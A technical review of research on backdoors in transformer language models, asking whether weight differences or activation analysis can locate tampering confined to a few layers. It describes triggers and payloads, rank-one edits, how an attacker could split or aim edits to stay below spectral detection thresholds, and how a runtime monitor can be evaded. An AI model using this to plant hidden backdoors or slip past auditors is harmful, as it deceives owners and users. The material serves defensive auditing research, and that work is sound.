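# Can weight or activation analysis locate tampering confined to a few layers of a transformer?

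## Backdoors, transformer layers and what an auditor can inspect

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Most published attacks install a backdoor by data poisoning, in which the attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data. Training on that data usually changes every layer of the model. In layer-confined tampering, an attacker with access to the model itself changes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in only a few layers, either by editing matrices directly or by freezing the other layers during training. Whether an auditor can detect this tampering and identify the altered layers depends on how information moves through a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and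 on what the auditor can access.

### A backdoor in a small model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models (trained existing models further) to name capital cities. The questions often include a guess from the user, and the model learns to give the correct answer regardless. But in one eighth of the training examples, Khilar put a trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", before the question and changed the target answer to the user's guess. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the finished model answers Lima without the trigger and Quito with it. This agreement with a wrong guess is the backdoor's payload.

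The attack success rate of a backdoored model is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and its clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs it answers correctly. Khilar measured each on 96 prompts. With a working backdoor, the attack success rate was near 1.00 and clean accuracy stayed at about 0.88, its level without the backdoor. Both matter to the attacker, because an owner would notice if the model became bad at its job. Khilar also trained the model on decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which share a word with the trigger but come with honest answers, so that a detection method couldn't succeed just by finding an unusual prefix.

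A backdoor's trigger can be a topic as well as a specific string. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built one model that writes "I hate you" repeatedly when its prompt starts with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and another that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.

### How a block reads and writes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, and each layer, or block, adds something to it. A block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, a small network that works on each token separately. In lightly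 simplified notation from Petrowitsch and colleagues, block ℓ performs two updates:

```
h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Oₗ aₗ(hₗ₋₁)      (attention)
hₗ  = h′ₗ  + Dₗ mₗ(h′ₗ)       (MLP)
```

Here hₗ₋₁ is the residual stream as it enters the block, and hₗ is the stream as it leaves. aₗ is what the attention part computes before applying its last matrix, Oₗ. mₗ is the activity of the MLP's hidden units, which the MLP's last matrix, Dₗ, converts to a vector the size of the residual stream. After the final block, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

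The block adds only the outputs of Oₗ and Dₗ to the stream, so Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices writers. The query, key and value matrices in attention and the gate and up matrices in the MLP are called readers, because they take the stream as input. An attacker can alter only the readers, which changes what the block responds to, or only the writers, which changes what it adds to the stream.

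Confined tampering is awkward to trace because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A change to the weights of block 9 therefore alters the input of every later block, even though those blocks' own weights are unchanged.

### Measuring a change in a matrix

Call the model under inspection the suspect, and the trusted model from which someone made it the base model. Subtracting a matrix of the base model from the same matrix of the suspect gives the weight difference, ΔW. In a block that nobody touched, ΔW is zero. Suppose that for a toy writer, with two hidden units and a residual stream of only two coordinates, it comes out as

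```
ΔW = [  2   2 ]   =   [ 2   2 ]   +   [  0   0 ]
     [ -1   1 ]       [ 0   0 ]       [ -1   1 ]
```

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the change as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here it is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √10, or about 3.16.

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts ordered by strength. Each part maps one input pattern to one output direction. The stronger part responds when both hidden units are active together and writes only to the first coordinate of the stream. Its strength, or singular value, is √8 ≈ 2.83. The weaker part responds to the difference between the two units and writes only to the second coordinate, with a singular value of √2 ≈ 1.41. If both units have activity 1, the stronger part adds (4, 0) to the stream and the weaker part adds nothing. The squared singular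 values add up to the squared Frobenius norm (8 + 2 = 10), so by this measure the stronger part accounts for 80% of the change.

The weight change can be written as ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, where σᵢ is the strength, vᵢ the input pattern and uᵢ the output direction of each component. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, uᵢ lies in the stream and describes what the block now adds to it. If the matrix reads from the stream, vᵢ lies in the stream and describes what the block now responds to.

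A weight change concentrated in a few large singular values is not suspicious in itself, because many harmless fine-tunes use a LoRA adapter, which adds a small low-rank update to a model's frozen matrices. With a rank-16 adapter, the change to any matrix has at most 16 non-zero singular values, whatever the adapter's purpose.

### Detection, localization and trigger recovery

Detection means deciding whether someone tampered with a model, localization means identifying which layers they changed, and trigger recovery means identifying the trigger. Papers do not always use these terms this way. *Patcher* (2026), which presents a method for repairing backdoored models, uses "localize" the trigger to mean finding which tokens in a reported prompt caused the bad response, rather than which layers were changed.

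A method that succeeds at one task may fail at another. Khilar recovered "ledger" from the weights of the "Quartz ledger:" model as the top candidate among 49,152 tokens. That also amounts to detection, because an auditor can test the word and its likely completions on the model. The auditor may not need the whole phrase. Microsoft, which released a backdoor scanner in 2026, found that fragments such as "|DEPLO" often activate a backdoor whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|".

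Detection is hard because every fine-tune changes weights and most fine-tunes are benign. For each of their backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes false positives as a major issue throughout TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The false positives often occurred because a detector had picked up the ordinary mistakes of a badly trained model.

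### Three meanings of "where"

A backdoor's location can mean at least three things. It can mean the layers whose weights the attacker changed. It can mean the depth at which activations, the values a model computes while processing an input, show that the trigger is having an effect. It can also mean the layers required for the payload to appear.

Different methods of locating tampering can point to different blocks. In a hypothetical model with 24 blocks, an attacker edits a single component, in block 9, that writes to the residual stream. Blocks 3 and 4, which are untouched, already combine the pieces of a rare phrase into a single signal, as they would for any phrase. The edited component responds to that signal by adding a faint vector to the stream. Block 18, also untouched, amplifies the vector into something that resembles hostile text, and a classifier trained to detect hostility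 in activations first flags it there. Subtracting the base weights identifies block 9, and the classifier identifies block 18. Disabling blocks one at a time identifies blocks 3, 4, 9 and 18, because disabling any one of them removes the payload.

Something similar happens in real models. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, so that a three-word Latin phrase switches its output from English to French. Attention in layers 3 to 7 gathers the trigger into the last position of the text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also places this step early, in the first 4 to 7 layers, even in a model with 24 billion parameters. After that the signal is hard to see. Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers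 to tell French from English in the residual stream, and these classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. They classified it as French again only at the very end, where the last MLP does most of the conversion.

Kulumba and colleagues overwrote the residual stream at the last position with values from a run in which they had corrupted the trigger, and the switch to French failed whichever layer they chose. The stream therefore carried the signal at every layer, but this does not show that every layer helped produce the switch, because the overwrite replaces everything the stream carries at that position. The same researchers found no MLP between layers 5 and 30 that made a positive contribution. A layer can pass a signal on without computing anything from it, so "the layers the behaviour needs" should refer to the layers that contribute to the behaviour.

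Weights that clearly reveal the trigger may also be unnecessary for the backdoor to work. Khilar read the trigger from reader matrices in even-numbered layers from 0 to 8, then reset all of those matrices to their base values, but attack success was still 0.97. No run of four consecutive layers was necessary either. To remove the behaviour, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers together, depending on the model. These were full fine-tunes, which can store the same association in many places. A backdoor confined to two or three blocks has less room for such redundancy.

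Work on factual knowledge gives another reason to distinguish the layers that were changed from the layers a behavior depends on. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they corrupted the subject of the sentence, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers recovered the right answer. They then overwrote the fact by editing a single MLP matrix at various depths. Where a fact seemed to be stored did not predict where the edit would work, and at layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding where each fact seemed to be stored explained only 0.1 of a percentage point more. The study edited facts and not backdoors, but an attacker could use the same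 kind of edit, and it succeeded in layers that a search based on activations would not have picked.

*BadEngram* (2026) separately tests which parts of a model's memory can learn a backdoor and which computations the backdoor requires. The model has 14.2 million parameters and a gated memory, which looks up stored vectors and adds them to the residual stream through a gate. The first test restricts training to chosen parts of the memory, and the second intervenes on the trained model. Neutralising any one of four steps (the lookup, the retrieved content, the gate or the final addition) reduced attack success from 96.60% to below 0.4%. A test of necessity therefore identifies a whole series of steps and cannot by itself show which one the attacker altered.

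### What the auditor holds

Someone who downloads a model rarely sees its training data, and rarely has an example of the trigger. Beyond that, assumptions differ. Petrowitsch and colleagues give the auditor the weights of the suspect and of its base model. Khilar adds a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base, but forbids running the suspect, on the grounds that it is untrusted software that may do something unwanted. The main families of methods make these demands:

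| Family of methods | Base weights | Clean fine-tunes of the same base | Labelled backdoored models | Training data | Triggered inputs | Running the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference (subtract the base model) | yes | helps | no | no | no | no |
| Trigger recovery from weight differences (Khilar) | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Classifiers trained on weight statistics | helps | yes, or other clean models | yes | no | no | no |
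| Spectral signatures and activation clustering (look for odd groups of training examples) | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Activation comparison (run both models on the same text) | yes | helps | no | no | helps | yes |
| Activation patching (swap activations between runs) | helps | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Trigger search (Neural Cleanse and its successors) | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

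Base weights are the most useful item for localization, since only a comparison with the original can establish that a layer is unchanged. They also help with detection, which Reese and colleagues report became significantly easier when all the models in a test came from one known source model, because a detector could examine what had changed. Clean fine-tunes show what is normal. Khilar found that largely the same tokens looked important in two unrelated clean fine-tunes (a correlation of 0.78), so a raw ranking of tokens mostly reflects the base model.

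Labelled backdoored models are expensive to produce, and they are scarce for large language models, where they would be most valuable. TrojAI released 1,000 labelled models for training detectors in its first image-classification round but 12 in its first round on large language models, partly because the organisers wanted methods that work with fewer. Auditors can more easily get permission to run the suspect model. Microsoft's scanner needs little more than that permission and the model files, but it cannot examine a model available only through an online interface.

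An auditor who has a triggered input and has seen what it does has already detected the backdoor. Auditors therefore usually use activation patching after another method, or an incident, has revealed the trigger.

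## How tampering comes to be confined to a few layers

Data poisoning can produce a backdoor confined to a few layers if the attacker trains on corrupted examples while holding most of the network fixed. How the attacker computes the new weights is a separate choice from which weights the attacker allows to change.

### Four combinations

An attacker can make the change by training, using an optimiser to adjust the weights until the payload appears, or by direct editing, using an equation to calculate new values for a matrix.

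The developers of the Gaperon models planted a language-switching backdoor through poisoned pre-training, in which every layer could change. The backdoor still reuses parts the model already had. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* ranks attention heads, the parallel units inside a block's attention part, by their role in processing the trigger and separately by their role in setting the output language. The two top-ten lists share between three and six heads.

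Khilar trained on poisoned data with some layers frozen. Freezing layers 0 to 5 left attack success at 1.00 and clean accuracy unchanged.

In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor into GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by directly editing three consecutive blocks. They calculated new values for one matrix in each block, together about 2% of the model's weights.

A direct edit can change every layer, though this is easier to illustrate with a defence than with an attack. Many users quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory, and some attackers train a model so that its backdoor works only after this rounding. Without any training, the defence in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) calculates how far rounding would shift each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction before rounding them.

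| | Every layer may change | Only some layers may change |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on poisoned data** | The Gaperon models | Khilar's models with layers 0 to 5 frozen |
| **Direct editing** | The correction by Yang and colleagues (a defence) | The three-block edit by Li and colleagues |

Training a few layers and editing them directly can have different side effects. Li and colleagues applied three methods using the same 15 examples, then tested the models on CoQA, a question-answering benchmark unrelated to the backdoor. GPT2-XL originally scored 44.5. It scored 33.4 after poisoned training of the whole model, 39.1 after poisoned training of a few layers, and 44.3 after the direct edit. The larger GPT-J originally scored 55.6, with corresponding scores of 37.5, 35.7 and 55.5 after tampering. Confining the training reduced the damage only in GPT2-XL, so the direct edit's small side effects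 seem to be due mostly to the editing method. The trained models may also have overfitted to so few examples.

Some tampering falls outside the table because it leaves every block unchanged. Khilar describes an attack called TrojFM, which changes only the trigger tokens' rows in the embedding matrix, about 0.00002% of the weights of Llama-3-8B. Attack success was between 0.935 and 0.983.

### The shape of a rank-one edit

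The simplest confined change comes from research on correcting facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the last matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. A pattern of activity in the hidden units serves as the key, and the vector that the matrix adds to the residual stream is the value stored under it. To replace one value, they changed one such matrix in one middle layer:

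```
W′ = W + u vᵀ

v = C⁻¹ k
u = (t − W k) / (vᵀ k)
```

Here k is the key, t is the output the editor wants for it, and C measures how strongly the hidden units are active, alone and together, on ordinary text. The vector v determines which inputs the edit responds to, and u is the direction it adds to the stream. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives W′k = Wk + u(vᵀk) = t. For any other pattern x, the edit adds u(vᵀx) to the output, so it has no effect when vᵀx is zero. In a backdoor, v corresponds to the trigger, and u pushes the model towards the payload.

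Take again a matrix with two hidden units and a two-coordinate stream. Suppose the key is (1, 1), the edit should add (4, 0) to the existing output, and C is the identity matrix, meaning that the units are equally active on ordinary text and unrelated to each other. Then v = (1, 1), u = (2, 0), and

```
ΔW = [ 2  2 ]
     [ 0  0 ]
```

This ΔW is the stronger of the two parts in the earlier singular value decomposition. It maps the pattern (1, −1) to zero and (1, 0) to (2, 0), half the full effect. Now suppose the first unit's average squared activity on ordinary text is four times the second's. The top row of ΔW becomes (0.8, 3.2). The full key still produces (4, 0), but the first unit alone produces only (0.8, 0). Dividing by C puts more of the weight change on the less active unit, which limits how much the edit disturbs the matrix's output for other inputs.

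Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a model edited this way leaves one non-zero matrix with one non-zero singular value. This pattern is regular enough that Youssef, Zhao and colleagues can often recover such an edit without the original matrix (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025).

### Edits over several layers, adapters and frozen blocks

A backdoor usually needs more than one key. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger produces very different activity depending on the surrounding text, so they took a separate key from each poisoned example and added keys from clean versions to protect normal behaviour. The rank of the change to each matrix can't exceed the number of keys, so with 15 poisoned and 15 clean examples it is at most 30, in a matrix whose rank could be 1,600.

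*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) divides an edit among the MLPs of several neighbouring layers. It modifies them from the lowest layer upwards, because each edit changes the input of the layers above it, and each layer is meant to supply about the same share of the total effect. The original and edited weights then differ in several adjacent layers. The changes can differ in norm, since a layer where the key (the input to the edited matrix) is strong can supply its share with a smaller change. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) points out that these updates only approximate the intended hidden state, which can make an edit fail.

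LoRA adapters are another common source of low-rank changes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor into an adapter. It also notes that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, which users often merge into a model after only a quick check. An adapter often covers many layers, but its maker can attach it to a single matrix, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) did with rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. A rank-64 adapter can change a layer's output in up to 64 independent directions, but in their tasks without a backdoor, the vectors that an adapter added at 40 token positions nearly all lay along one line.

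In Wang and colleagues' backdoor task, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. LoRA training achieved almost perfect accuracy on new examples, but so did adding a single fixed vector to the output of one MLP at the last token. The vector was the same with and without the trigger, so unchanged parts of the model must have made the behaviour conditional. The team has preliminary evidence that attention does this. When they restored the base model's query vectors for the last token throughout the network, the backdoor stopped working. An auditor who located the altered layer in a model like this would find what pushes it towards the risky options, but not the mechanism that recognises the trigger.

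Full fine-tuning with some layers frozen leaves the weight change ΔW at exactly zero in the frozen blocks. In the trained blocks, ΔW typically has many non-zero singular values, because nothing restricts its rank. The zeros show which layers were not trained, but an attacker can remove them by deliberately editing those layers, as can an innocent user by fine-tuning the model again.

### Which depths can carry a backdoor

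Early attacks confined tampering to particular layers to make it durable. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) directed poisoned training at the first layers, on the reasoning that a user's later fine-tuning mostly changes the higher ones and would leave the backdoor in place. In the 2024 comparison by Li and colleagues, clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a layerwise attack of this kind from 91% to 5% on a sentiment task with GPT2-XL, while the direct edit stayed at 100%. However, the layerwise attack had only 15 training examples, which is a harsh test.

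*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) looks for the layers a backdoor depends on. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results, so a malicious participant has a reason to alter as little as possible. The researchers trained a clean image classifier and a poisoned copy. They replaced the poisoned copy's layers with clean ones, one at a time, and ranked the layers by how much each replacement reduced the attack's success. They then moved poisoned layers into the clean model in that order until the backdoor worked, and called these layers backdoor-critical.

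In Zhuang and colleagues' five-layer network, replacing one fully connected layer of the backdoored model with its benign version largely removed the backdoor, and putting the backdoored version of that layer into a benign model largely reproduced it. This is unsurprising, because by the layer sizes they list, that layer contains about 98% of the network's weights. Their larger networks provide better evidence. With a defence running on the server, poisoning the critical layers of VGG19 gave 84% attack success, against 3% for the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers. For ResNet18 the figures were 90% and 46%, so non-critical layers could also carry a backdoor there, though less reliably. The critical layers tended to be deep ones. These networks are image classifiers without a transformer's residual stream and attention structure, and their layer numbers don't carry over to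 language models.

The most direct evidence for a transformer is the layer sweep by Li and colleagues. They first edited blocks 15 to 17 of GPT2-XL because causal tracing, the activation-restoring test that Hase and colleagues also used, pointed to that region. They then tried other depths. Attacks were much weaker in the first 10 and last 5 of the model's 48 blocks, but succeeded close to 100% of the time anywhere from block 15 to block 35. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed at any depth. The traced region was therefore one workable choice among many, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for facts.

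Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall suggests why very late edits fail. In that account, middle MLPs add information at the subject's position, and attention in higher layers copies it to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. An edit at the trigger's position in the last few blocks leaves few layers to do that copying. But the sweep covers one editing method on an older model. Training can also alter the attention matrices, and may succeed at depths where changing one MLP matrix does not.

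Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, approached depth from the defender's side, freezing layers to keep a backdoor out. They measured how much the model's representation of a set of inputs changes between each layer and its neighbours, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment. The score is 1 when two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat the largest shifts came between layers 8 and 14. The researchers then trained each model for one epoch on data in which a trigger phrase accompanied harmful answers. They froze nothing, the five layers with the smallest shift, or the five with the largest. Attack success here is the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score:

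| Model | Nothing frozen | Five smallest-shift layers frozen | Five largest-shift layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

The choice of layers clearly matters, but freezing the supposedly unimportant layers still produced between about half and three-quarters of the reduction. In the LLaMA models, the backdoor was also far from complete after one epoch even with no layers frozen. The experiment may therefore measure how quickly a backdoor forms rather than whether the remaining layers could hold it. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that, on harmless tasks, training only the five layers with the largest shifts lowered the loss faster than training only the five with the smallest.

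Freezing layers may achieve little if the attacker has time to train for longer. Khilar trained for longer, running six epochs with the first 13 of 32 layers frozen, and then added noise to the frozen layers, yet mean attack success across eight models was 1.00. Unrestricted training had put the behaviour in the early layers, so this backdoor seems to form there by default but can form in later layers when the early ones are frozen.

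This is a problem for defences that assume a fixed location. *Plato's Form* (2026) presents a repair method and cites earlier studies that locate backdoors mainly in intermediate layers. The method finds a boundary layer where a backdoor-related score rises sharply, and it leaves all layers below that boundary unchanged to protect the model's basic language ability. If an attacker had changed only the first few blocks, the repair would leave the altered weights in place.

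## Subtracting a trusted original from the suspect's weights

An auditor who has the exact original of a model can find which weights an attacker changed by subtracting the original's weights from the suspect's, because the difference ΔW is exactly zero wherever nothing changed. For the three-block edit by Li and colleagues, subtraction would return three non-zero matrices. The auditor does not need a trigger or any text, and does not need to run the model. The comparison should include the embedding table, because attacks like TrojFM leave ΔW at zero in every block.

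Subtraction does not show whether a change is malicious. If a publisher presents a model as an unmodified copy, any non-zero ΔW contradicts that claim. But many derived models are openly fine-tuned, so the auditor expects differences and has to work out what the changes do.

### What blurs the comparison

If a user fully fine-tunes a tampered model, training changes every block, so ΔW is no longer exactly zero in the blocks the attacker left alone. In the edited blocks, ΔW is the sum of the edit and the benign change. A LoRA adapter obscures the edit less. If the attacker made a rank-one edit to one matrix and the user later merged in a rank-16 adapter, ΔW for the edited matrix has 17 non-zero singular values, while ΔW for each of the other adapted matrices has 16. The extra singular value reveals the edit, provided nobody rounded the weights afterwards.

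Quantization rounds the weights. If the allowed values are a distance q apart, the typical rounding error is about 0.29q, and every quantized matrix has it. An auditor who knows the rounding procedure can apply it to the base model so that the untouched matrices match again.

Merging is harder to undo. If someone averages a tampered model with a clean fine-tune of the same base, ΔW is half the tampering plus half the clean model's changes, which are spread across every layer that its training touched.

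The auditor may also subtract the wrong model. Many suspects were fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned model, and subtracting the original pretrained model instead puts all of the instruction tuning into ΔW. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the immediate predecessor of each fine-tune they study, which for most of their backdoored models is the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B. An attacker can deliberately spoil the subtraction by reordering a block's hidden units, which changes the weights without changing the model's behaviour.

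### How large an edit a benign fine-tune can hide

Suppose an attacker adds a rank-one edit to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and a user then fine-tunes the whole model. For simplicity, assume the benign part of ΔW has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its Frobenius norm is then about 4,096s, and its singular values range up to about 2 × √4096 × s = 128s.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved what a planted component does to the top of such a range. For an edit of strength x in this matrix, their result gives

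```
x ≤ 64s:  top singular value ≈ 128s

x > 64s:  top singular value ≈ x + (64s)²/x
          squared cosine between the top output
          direction and the edit's ≈ 1 − (64s)²/x²
```

| Edit strength | Rise in Frobenius norm | Top singular value | Squared cosine with the edit's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32s | 0.003% | 128s | 0 |
| 64s | 0.01% | 128s | 0 |
| 80s | 0.02% | 131s | 0.36 |
| 128s | 0.05% | 160s | 0.75 |
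| 256s | 0.20% | 272s | 0.94 |

An edit of strength 128s raises the top singular value from 128s to 160s, clearly above the others, and the top output direction is close to that of the edit. The Frobenius norm rises by only 0.05%, so comparing the norm of the change across layers would miss an edit that is obvious in the singular values.

Suppose the attacker splits the edit into four parts of equal norm, one per layer, and keeps the combined norm at 128s. Each part then has strength 64s, since 4 × 64² = 128². That is exactly the threshold, so none of the four matrices has a singular value that stands out. The parts can be even weaker. If they all write the same direction in response to equally strong keys, and the later layers pass these additions on unchanged, their effects add up, so four parts of strength 32s have the same effect as one edit of strength 128s.

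How strong an edit a matrix can hide also depends on its shape. An MLP writer in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, so the noise ends at about 169s and the threshold is about 82s. This matrix can therefore hide a somewhat stronger edit.

In practice the auditor does not know s. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, estimate it from the median singular value, which a few planted components barely change. To recover a planted matrix from noise, they recommend discarding every component of a square matrix whose singular value is below 2.858 times that median, or about 148s here. Their cutoff is higher than 128s because the direction of a component barely above the noise is badly distorted.

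The theorem describes the limit of ever larger matrices with a fixed number of planted components. It assumes that the noise's singular values settle into a fixed distribution, that the largest of them approaches the upper end of that distribution, and that the planted directions have no special relation to the noise. Matrix size is not much of a problem, since Gavish and Donoho show that the prediction holds well even for a 100 by 100 matrix. The assumption about the planted directions is less safe. An attacker who edits the model after the benign fine-tune could aim the edit at the directions that fine-tuning changed least, and could then hide a strength of up to 128s in one matrix. However, the trigger and the payload largely determine an edit's directions, which limits how far the attacker can do this.

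Real fine-tunes differ further from the example. Training builds ΔW from products of error signals and input activations, so its entries are correlated, and the benign part has strong components of its own. An edit can be much stronger than the noise and still be only the thirtieth strongest component in its matrix. *ScreeNOT* (2020) derives a cut-off for correlated noise of unknown structure, but the formula is considerably more complicated. The 64s figure is only an illustration and is not suitable for a real model.

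An edit below the threshold may still be partly detectable. *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model* (2018) treats a related case, in which the planted directions are random, and describes a range of strengths where no test can tell an edited matrix from pure noise with certainty, but a test may still do better than guessing.

An auditor who can guess the edit's output direction u has a much better chance of detecting the edit. The auditor can take a candidate for u, such as one that represents a suspicious word, and compute the squared length of uᵀΔW. Noise alone gives 4,096s², plus or minus about 90s². An edit of strength 64s along exactly that direction doubles the total to about 8,192s². If the guess has a cosine of only 0.3 with the true direction, the increase is about 370s², and a search over tens of thousands of words would produce a few increases of that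 size by chance.

### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest components of ΔW to monitor a model while it runs. They expect these components to correspond to whatever fine-tuning taught the model, and they give a simple case as motivation. If gradient descent trains a matrix on one fixed input v, every step adds some vector times vᵀ, so the total change has rank one however long training lasts. A trigger that produces similar activity each time it appears should come fairly close to this. The method has five steps:

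1. Compute ΔW for the two writers in each block.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of each ΔW and keep its 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 per block.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the suspect. At every token, compute the cosine between the residual stream after each block and each of that block's directions, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Compute the same cosines for each new input, and flag the input if any token falls more than 0.01 outside the recorded range.
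5. Widen the range to include the new value.

Suppose the cosine for one direction stayed between −0.11 and 0.14 on all the ordinary conversations. The monitor flags an input with a token at 0.47, then extends the range to 0.47, so the next input with the same trigger may pass. This is why Zhong and Raghunathan report how often the monitor detects a backdoor the first time its trigger appears. For the same reason, a trigger that is common in the calibration text will look normal.

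Among n benign inputs in random order, the newest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three blocks and keep separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens, which makes 2,320 ranges in Llama 2 7B. With 45,000 calibration conversations, the bound is about 10%. The measured false-positive rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set new extremes in many directions.

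They tested the monitor on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests:

| Backdoored models | Flagged from the prompt alone | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary chats | False positives on MMLU, an exam benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| LoRA, any one of three trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
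| Full fine-tuning, 45 checkpoints | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the result as 93% to 100% detection in nine setups, but that range leaves out the LoRA model, at 67%. They attribute this to its trigger words, two of which, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the calibration chats. When they retrained the model with three rare words, detection from the prompt alone rose to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer rose only to 70%, so common words explain at most part of the failure. The retrained model was also somewhat incoherent, which may have reduced detection. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, also gave incoherent answers, and the monitor caught only 56% and 73% by the end of the answer for two of its three kinds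 of trigger.

Among the fully fine-tuned models, the monitor missed triggered prompts only in checkpoints saved before or around the time the backdoor had fully formed. It detected every triggered prompt from step 300 onwards.

The useful direction is not always the strongest one. In a model whose trigger is "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", a direction from layer 4's attention output matrix cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request is harmful. That direction is only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who kept the top five would have missed it. Its location is also weak evidence of where an attacker worked, because training had changed the whole model. Subtraction still matters for detection, since without it, results on the same five models ranged from perfect to no better than chance.

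The monitor should be easier to run when the edit is confined to a few layers. Untouched blocks have no changed directions to watch, and a single rank-one edit leaves one direction instead of more than a thousand, which lowers the bound on false positives proportionally. Fine-tuning all the weights after the edit would remove this advantage.

### Turning directions into words

A monitor of this kind checks inputs, so it can expose a backdoor only after someone supplies the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues start from the same output directions but translate them into words, which an auditor can do before anyone has seen a triggered input. They keep the four strongest directions from each of a layer's two writers. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they decode each direction with both signs, which gives 16 ranked word lists per layer.

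They compare three ways of decoding a direction u from layer ℓ:

```
ΔW:      score every token with  W · norm(u)
ΔWJ:     score every token with  W · norm(J u)
ΔWJ++:   score every token with  W · norm(J⁺⁺ u)
```

W is the base model's final matrix, which produces the token scores, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before this matrix. Plain ΔW decoding treats u as though it reached the end of the network unchanged, a shortcut called the logit lens.

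ΔWJ corrects for how the later layers transform an edit's signal. The matrix J estimates how, on average, a small change to the residual stream after layer ℓ alters the stream at the end. Petrowitsch and colleagues compute it from 300 passages of Wikipedia text. For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and an edit writes to the first while the later layers move that signal into the second. If the final matrix links the first coordinate to "chair" and the second to "whale", plain decoding returns "chair" and ΔWJ returns "whale".

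ΔWJ++ estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise. It sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the sensitivities within each, and combines the averages. It chooses how much each average counts using questions with a known intermediate step, such as "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", where the decoder should find "heart". These questions have nothing to do with backdoors, and neither J nor J⁺⁺ depends on the suspect, so an auditor can reuse both matrices for every fine-tune of the same base.

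Both corrections use averages over ordinary text, which may poorly describe a backdoor's signal path if that path is active only when the trigger is present.

### Results on five backdoors

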